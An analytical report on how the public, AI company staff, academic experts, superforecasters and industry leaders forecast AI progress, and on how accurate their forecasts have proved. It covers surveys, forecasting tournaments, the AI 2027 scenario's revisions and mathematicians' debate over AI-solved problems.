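| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only adults who already use AI at work. The last row is about present experience, so the groups already differ in how much time they say AI saves them. They may still agree about what AI can do. Staff may save more time because they have better tools or more suitable work.

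The public's "don't know" answers make the Nobel gap a little hard to interpret. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose this option, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. The 39% is therefore equivalent to 31% to 34% of everyone asked. Counting every "don't know" as a yes would raise it to 52% at most, so the treatment of these answers can't explain the gap. Staff had no "don't know" option but could skip a question.

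The phrase "Nobel-level discovery" is more ambiguous. In 2024 two DeepMind researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein program AlphaFold. One respondent might count that as an AI making a Nobel-level discovery, while another might require an AI to choose the problem and solve it alone. The groups' answers may have differed partly because they interpreted the phrase differently.

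Morning Consult repeated the poll in late September with 7,613 adults, and the Nobel figure rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise of that size in such large samples. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem that month, which may have impressed some people, but the poll can't show why the answers changed.

Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the American economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 5.4% for adults, about twice the usual rate, and 17.1% for staff. These figures come from Anthropic's model, and many respondents might reject them. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed more to the difference than any other answer. The gap therefore reflects disagreement about how useful AI is for a given task, as well as about how soon it will be capable of harder ones.

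In a different survey, people outside the field expected slightly faster progress than the experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts that a panel gave in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The panel estimated when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

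That assumption excludes the possibility that AI never reaches this level or reaches it only after this century, so the medians would be later without it. The panel also answered before most of 2026's mathematical results.

The panel's date of 2050 can't be compared directly with the forecast of Anthropic's staff, 91% of whom expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, because the milestones are too different. A single discovery might come from one exceptional ability, whereas the panel's milestone requires AI to outdo good lawyers, editors, accountants and everyone else who works at a desk. The same person could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and the panel's milestone in 2050.

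### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a question can shift the answers by more than most groups differ from each other. In the 2023 survey of researchers, some people estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

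An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers were 69 years apart. The people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and naming real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

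The forecasts depended even on the form of the answer. Half the researchers received probabilities and supplied the years, and the others received years and supplied the probabilities. For the question about tasks, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second.

This makes it risky to compare a survey of insiders with a separate survey of outsiders. Anthropic's polls avoid much of the problem because both groups answered nearly the same questions within two weeks. But only half of the adults answered about 2030, while the rest answered about 2027.

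### Who expects to benefit

The best-known gap between experts and the public is about AI's benefits. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, reports that 73% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

These figures come from Pew Research Center and are older than they appear in the Index. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year. Most of the polling took place before or just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or presented at, AI conferences. Pew did not claim that they represented everyone in the field.

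Pew's question was about how AI will affect the way people do their jobs over the next 20 years, though people often shorten it to whether AI will be good for jobs. Someone might expect AI to make work easier for those who still have it while also eliminating many positions. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected fewer. That 25-point gap is half the size of the gap on how people do their jobs.

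Pew also found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them. The public was more hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected AI to have a positive effect, nearly twice the share who expected one on how people do their jobs. Among the experts, 84% expected a positive effect on medical care.

More recent polls have found the American public just as wary. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among young adults.

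Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys to see how much such results depend on wording. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose the middle answer. Offering a middle answer lowers the share of people who give a positive one. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so the wording affects only the size of the gap.

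*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a poll of more than 7,300 American adults, conducted in October 2026 by the polling company CivicScience for the news site Axios. They expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. *AI at Work* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of American workers, 51% of whom thought the use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Only 6% thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Groundwork Collaborative is an advocacy group that campaigns on economic inequality, so it had a reason to ask this, but the answers fit the other polls.

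### Does the gap concern progress at all?

In Anthropic's polls, both staff and American workers who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in the two groups. This suggests that the public's gloom about jobs doesn't come from doubting that AI will improve. Persuading the public that the staff are right about 2030 might therefore make it more worried.

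This is only a correlation, and an anxious person may give gloomy answers to both questions. But it suggests that the optimism about work that experts expressed in Pew's survey has little to do with expecting faster progress. They may instead expect to benefit themselves, or expect new jobs to replace the old ones.

People who use AI more tend to worry about it less, but here too it is hard to tell whether this is because of their experience or because they stand to gain more from it. In Anthropic's poll of late 2025, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it. However, Groundwork Collaborative found that 80% of college graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, while half of workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never did. Among the graduates, 46% expected AI to help them and improve their jobs,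 compared with 19% of workers with only a high school education.

According to The Decoder, worry about job losses in general rose with education in Anthropic's poll, so graduates are not simply more relaxed about AI. Many educated people apparently expect AI to be good for their own work but bad for employment. That is a forecast about who gains, and it has little to do with the speed of research.

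There is still a real disagreement about what AI will be able to do, whoever profits from it: in 2026, 39% of the American public expected it to make Nobel-level discoveries, compared with 91% of one company's staff. But the well-known gap over jobs is between the public and conference authors in 2024. Readers who treat the two as one gap will probably conclude that the public is more sceptical about the technology than it is.

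### Disagreements among insiders

Anthropic's staff are a poor guide to what the rest of the field expects. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Those respondents could still expect great discoveries from narrower systems or new approaches, but the result suggests that many academics had less faith in the companies' methods than the companies did, at least before 2026.

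Pew's experts were divided too. Among those who worked at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. About 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, but only 36% of the female experts did. That gap is larger than many of those pollsters report between whole countries or professions, so the mix of people in a sample can change its result considerably.

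Researchers disagree about whether fast progress is desirable. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 675 of them what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% wanted progress to be slower, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted it to be faster. Those who wanted slower progress held a view similar to that of the American adults who told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast.

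Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other researchers did. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when this would happen, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". The forecasts varied so widely that many respondents must have underestimated their disagreement.

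The survey may also have missed some of the field's leading figures. AI Impacts emailed researchers at 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part, but only 15% responded. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. Senior and junior respondents gave similar estimates of how likely an extremely bad outcome was, but they may still judge the pace of progress differently.

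## Whose expectations of AI progress have proved accurate?

The founders of AI greatly overestimated how much progress the next few decades would bring. Most people who have made forecasts for specific dates since 2022 underestimated progress, at least on test scores and mathematics, and superforecasters and the public were usually further off than AI experts. People who expected jobs and economic output to change little have been right so far, and some of the boldest forecasts by company leaders have already failed to come true by the dates given.

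### The founders and the early polls

In 1965, Dreyfus accused the field of stagnating, while Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him. In 1985, Simon's deadline, the field's showpiece was XCON, a program that configured computer orders.

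*Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, lists similar misses. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000.

Later insiders were more careful. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled 80 fellows of AAAI about superintelligence. None expected it within ten years, a forecast that proved correct in March 2026, and a quarter thought it would never come. Outsiders were less cautious than insiders in a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, which asked when machines would do human jobs as well as people. Readers of a news article about AI gave this a 90% chance by 2060, while AI experts gave it the same chance by 2109.

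### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
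|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. Multiplying the four probabilities makes the full set of results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but this assumes the outcomes were independent. All four resulted from better language models, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

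Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, but the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' forecast and 60 times the actual amount. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate. The typical member of either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

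### FrontierMath

The clearest recent case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. In the summer of 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a new panel, and asked it to forecast the best score at three future dates. The best model in Epoch AI's own tests had then solved 19% of the problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the median forecasts. The scores in the last column come from Epoch AI and from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

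| Forecast for the end of | Experts | Public | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. By September 2026, models had passed every group's median forecast for 2030, more than four years early.

The experts' forecasts look somewhat better when the panel's ranges are considered. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3% by the end of 2025, so the actual score was just inside the range. For 2030, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 93%. The experts therefore thought a score like 94% was quite possible, but not nearly so soon.

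Todd blames some of his low forecasts on thinking in percentage points, when scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. That mistake explains little of the miss on FrontierMath. Between April and December 2025, the best score rose from 19% to 41%, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 2.9. Multiplying the odds by 2.9 again over the next eight and a half months gives 67%. A forecaster who knew the 2025 figures and correctly projected an S-shaped curve from them would still have been 27 points too low.

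OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, has all 290 of the problems in question and the solutions to 237, so one might suspect that access to the answers raised the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. If the set still had 290 problems in September, a score of 94% means about 273 were solved. Even a model that solved all 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had would have needed to solve 36 of the other 53, or 68%, which is still well above the experts' median for 2027.

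### A famous problem by 2054

AI researchers were much less accurate about mathematical research. Todd reports that over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences were surveyed in December 2024 on when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

A median date doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the 2023 round of the same survey. Researchers estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Many researchers in 2024 therefore probably gave dates well before 2054. A 50% date of 2054 also leaves some chance of success by 2026, though it can't be a large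 one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did only a little better nine months later. In *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts.

These numbers are close to what someone would estimate without considering AI. People had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of another is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. Some forecasters reasoned from this record. Others pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which made a prize by 2027 almost impossible however capable AI became. This waiting period partly explains their low figures for 2027, but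 it is a weaker explanation for 2030.

Mathematicians' expertise did not help them much in predicting what AI would do in their field. Those who doubted AI tended to say that the Olympiad was a poor guide because its problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the prize problems. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, 15 months later.

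### Todd's scoring, checked against the panel

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The ranking favours his own view, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But he also criticised his own forecasting, including the 7% chance he had given AI of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

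The panel's reports mostly support the direction of his verdict but correct some of the details. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. He probably has the year wrong, because the panel asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, and experts expected almost exactly 32% for 2025. If he meant 2025, his forecast was about nine points too low.

He also writes that most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that a model reached it in April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's forecast and slightly below the other two. All three groups had expected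 about as much progress in the whole of 2026 as had already happened by early May.

The most misleading item is the share of working time in which people use AI. Todd notes that most forecasters expected it to be 4% by the end of 2025 and that the real figure was 5.7%. But the panel had started from a figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study. A later draft suggested about 4.1% for November 2024, the middle of a wide range. The forecasters therefore underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, since they expected it to double and it grew by something like 40%.

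The experts on this panel were not all insiders. Of the 339 who answered, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, few of them statistically significant. Economists who study AI did about as well as people who build it. The public differed more from the experts, expecting slower progress in 71% of the comparisons and faster progress in 21%.

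### How fast was AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Many readers thought it absurdly fast. In February 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace in the scenario. They estimated that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and raised that to about 75% in July after more data came in.

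At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, an event set two years after publication in the scenario would take just over three years, and at 0.75 times the pace it would take two years and eight months.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
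| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The total depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions before averaging. Counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84 in February. Time horizons alone give 1.04 or 0.66, because the chart published with the scenario did not match the model behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

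One scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it was still more accurate than most of the panel's forecasts, which were far too slow. The scenario did underestimate revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to 18. The table applies a stricter test, whether each forecast came true by its own date. Most of the forecasts come from Murphy and colleagues' list.

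| Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, December 2024: AI will probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025: close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, within a year or 18 months | About two months late, and OpenAI did it |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within six months | Missed its date |
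| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: general AI during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years | Open until May 2030 |

Hassabis's forecast fits Todd's rule very well, and in 2025 the panel's optimists cited it as one of the main reasons for their high estimates. Musk's does not fit the rule. He said in 2022 that general AI would arrive by 2029, and in late 2023 that AI would outdo the smartest human within three years. The most extreme forecasts are still unresolved, so it is too early to say that the leaders as a group were only a little too optimistic.

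Murphy and colleagues contrast these claims with their own experts, who on average gave 23% to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. Panellists were predicting which scenario their fellow panellists would choose in 2030, so the figure is not a plain probability. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording in response to criticism of *Introducing LEAP* on this point.

### Two critics

Gary Marcus was most wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed in 2026, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts.

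Marcus did better on claims of general intelligence. When Musk gave 2029 as his date for it, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass three of five tests, which included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The bet would still be open, but the proof test now looks much easier than the kitchen test. At the start of 2025, Marcus correctly predicted that there would be no general AI that year, and that companies would promote agents heavily while the agents remained unreliable outside narrow uses. *AI 2027* had made nearly the same prediction about agents, and its writers counted it as a success.

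Events in 2025 also supported another of his long-standing themes, that skill at tidy problems may not transfer to untidy ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says that people in the industry had hoped reasoning models trained on mathematics and code would improve at messier work too, but that as the year went on they saw much less of this improvement than they had expected.

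Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Carmakers were then promising driverless fleets within about three years. Brooks correctly predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025. Murphy and colleagues estimate that driverless cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

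But Brooks also said that no such service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited part of one city, before 2032. Waymo was doing this in San Francisco by 2024. He expected that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning. Language models became the next big thing within that period, although they are themselves a form of deep learning.

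Both critics were more accurate about machines that must cope with the physical world, or work without supervision, than about how much language models would improve. Neither made enough dated forecasts on the panel's questions for a direct comparison.

### Do the questions favour optimists?

Someone who always predicts high benchmark scores will look like a good forecaster. People write forecasting questions about tests that the best models still fail, the record score can't go down, and companies train their models for the popular tests.

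Results from 2025 suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
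| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. Optimistic benchmark forecasts began to prove more accurate mainly in 2026.

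Their biggest mistake was about money rather than a benchmark. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters made a similar mistake the next year, when they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

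For employment and economic growth, by contrast, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect by now, and there has been none. They deserve only some credit for this. Most things change slowly, so a rule that predicted no change also did well in the 2022 tournament. The panel's experts expect white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. That forecast could show which group is more accurate, but nobody can score it yet.

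Forecasts about self-driving cars may also change the ranking. For 2027, experts expected driverless vehicles to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips, the public 5% and superforecasters 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster explains his figure of 2.2%. He assumed that the share would roughly double every year, reaching about 17% in 2030. If he is right about 2027, superforecasters will have been more accurate than experts on this question, after being less accurate about AI's performance on tests.

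### The revisions of November 2026

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers, was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

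Three months later, their forecasts had moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it even odds before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

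Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. They inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiple that high by November. They calculate that the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the other measures had been running behind it.

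The revision depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the acceleration, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Several simpler calculations by Lifland and colleagues also give dates between 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress.

The institute's panel had been raising its expectations more gradually. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its members twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 levels for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters, who raised their ratings the most, had also underestimated progress more than the experts.

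## Why do practitioners and critics read the same results differently?

By late 2026, few well-informed critics denied that AI systems had solved hard problems. They disagreed with the systems' builders about how much the solutions mattered and what would come next. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups judge AI by different standards and try it on different kinds of work. Access to unreleased models and financial interest explain less. Sociologists have found that the people closest to a technology often doubt it most, which fits what AI builders say about their current tools but not what they expect of future ones.

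### Different yardsticks

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 looks different depending on what one wants from AI.

| Standard | Question | Answer two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Is the proof correct? | Yes |
| Understanding | Do mathematicians know why the hypothesis is true? | Not yet |
| Reliability | Could Claude do the same for another problem without an expert's guidance? | Unknown, since Levent Alpöge guided it for months |
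| Social effect | Has the proof changed anything outside mathematics? | Too early to say |

If people disagree because they use different standards, they should still disagree after accepting the same facts. Mathematicians did so in September 2026, the month OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration, reproduced in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and more than 7,200 people signed it within five days. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and say that companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

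The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. When a company rushes to announce an answer, there may be no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that AI's ideas will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to do that slow work.

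Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) distinguishes mathematicians who mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He belongs to the second group and did not want to call its attitude wrong.

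He nevertheless gives a good example of what the signatories want to protect. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive whole cubes never add up to another cube. He looked at the differences between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by 6 each time, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that higher powers follow the same pattern, with fourth powers eventually giving a constant difference of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. His attempt at the theorem failed completely, but he understood the subject much better when he later studied it.

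### The AI effect

Some practitioners suspect that critics change their standards whenever a machine meets them. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. In her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, many critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Douglas Hofstadter made the remark famous as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Tesler later said was a misquotation.

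The AI effect can hide any amount of progress. Suppose someone lists ten tasks that need intelligence, and machines learn to do four of them, or 40% of the list. If the person crosses off each task as soon as a machine can do it, machines will always be able to do 0% of the tasks left.

It is sometimes fair to think less of a task after a machine has done it. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so people learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. One can tell a fair correction from an excuse by checking whether the critics held their present standard before AI met the old one.

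The medallists do fairly well on this test. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the point of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and Gowers described the two attitudes to problem-solving in an essay 25 years ago. But mathematicians have not always acted on these principles. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, points out in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that universities hire people by their publication lists. He thinks it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

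Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the other response, which is closer to the AI effect than the medallists' is. He suggests that some celebrated problems may turn out not to be "especially difficult in the age of AI". But he welcomes this as a discovery about the problems, which shows that a person can think less of a task without belittling the machine that did it. He compares such problems to finding one's longitude at sea, which once attracted enormous effort and large prizes and now takes no skill.

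### Access and knowledge

AI companies have better models than they release, so their staff may have seen more. In that case, outsiders' opinions should catch up once the models come out. The delay is often short. OpenAI gives Gowers early access to some of its models, typically only a few days before release. Even a six-month delay would explain little of the disagreement about 2030, including the gap over Nobel-level discoveries (91% of Anthropic's staff against 39% of the public). Someone six months behind the staff, but otherwise of the same opinion, would expect by the end of 2030 what the staff expect by the middle of that year.

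Access to evidence matters more than access to models. Outsiders can't see much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's acceleration, so a reader who trusts METR and one who doesn't can reasonably draw different conclusions from what it publishes.

*What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a University College London survey in which AI researchers often attributed public distrust to ignorance. Public knowledge is patchy. In a British survey of 3,513 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 61% had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. But if ignorance were the main reason for the gap, the public should rate today's AI much lower than insiders do, and in Anthropic's poll it didn't.

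Roshni Modhvadia, who worked on the British survey, thinks people have detailed opinions about what AI could mean for society, and that these opinions don't depend on technical knowledge. Sharon Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, similarly wrote in December 2025 that AI companies keep trying to impress people with what their models can do, while the public wants to know about jobs, costs and who benefits.

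### Uneven abilities

Two people can form different impressions of the same model because it is much better at some tasks than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer or a person can easily verify success and open-ended ones. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

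The table uses invented figures to show how such a gap would affect people's impressions. Over a year, a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 15% to 20% on open-ended ones. Checkable tasks make up 80% of a programmer's work and 20% of an editor's.

| Person | Success rate at the start | Success rate a year later | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 43% | 76% | 33 |
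| Editor | 22% | 34% | 12 |

The programmer sees a much better model than the other user does, and sees it improving almost three times as fast. Both are right about their own work but will be wrong if they generalise from it.

Most AI builders, like the programmer, do work that is easy to check. Goldman quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as Roon, on "what a relief" it is when the company's coding agent fixes a problem late at night. If the kind of work matters more than the employer, outsiders whose work is easy to check should be about as impressed as the builders. Many mathematicians with no connection to AI companies do say that models have improved dramatically at mathematics. Designing a good test is more like the editor's work, and METR's staff, who see plenty of AI, found models' designs for new tests useless.

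### Money, careers and status

People who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to believe in it. But the company may also attract people who already believed in it, so an enthusiastic workforce doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term even in the 1950s grant proposal that introduced it, because John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a single name for a mixed set of projects.

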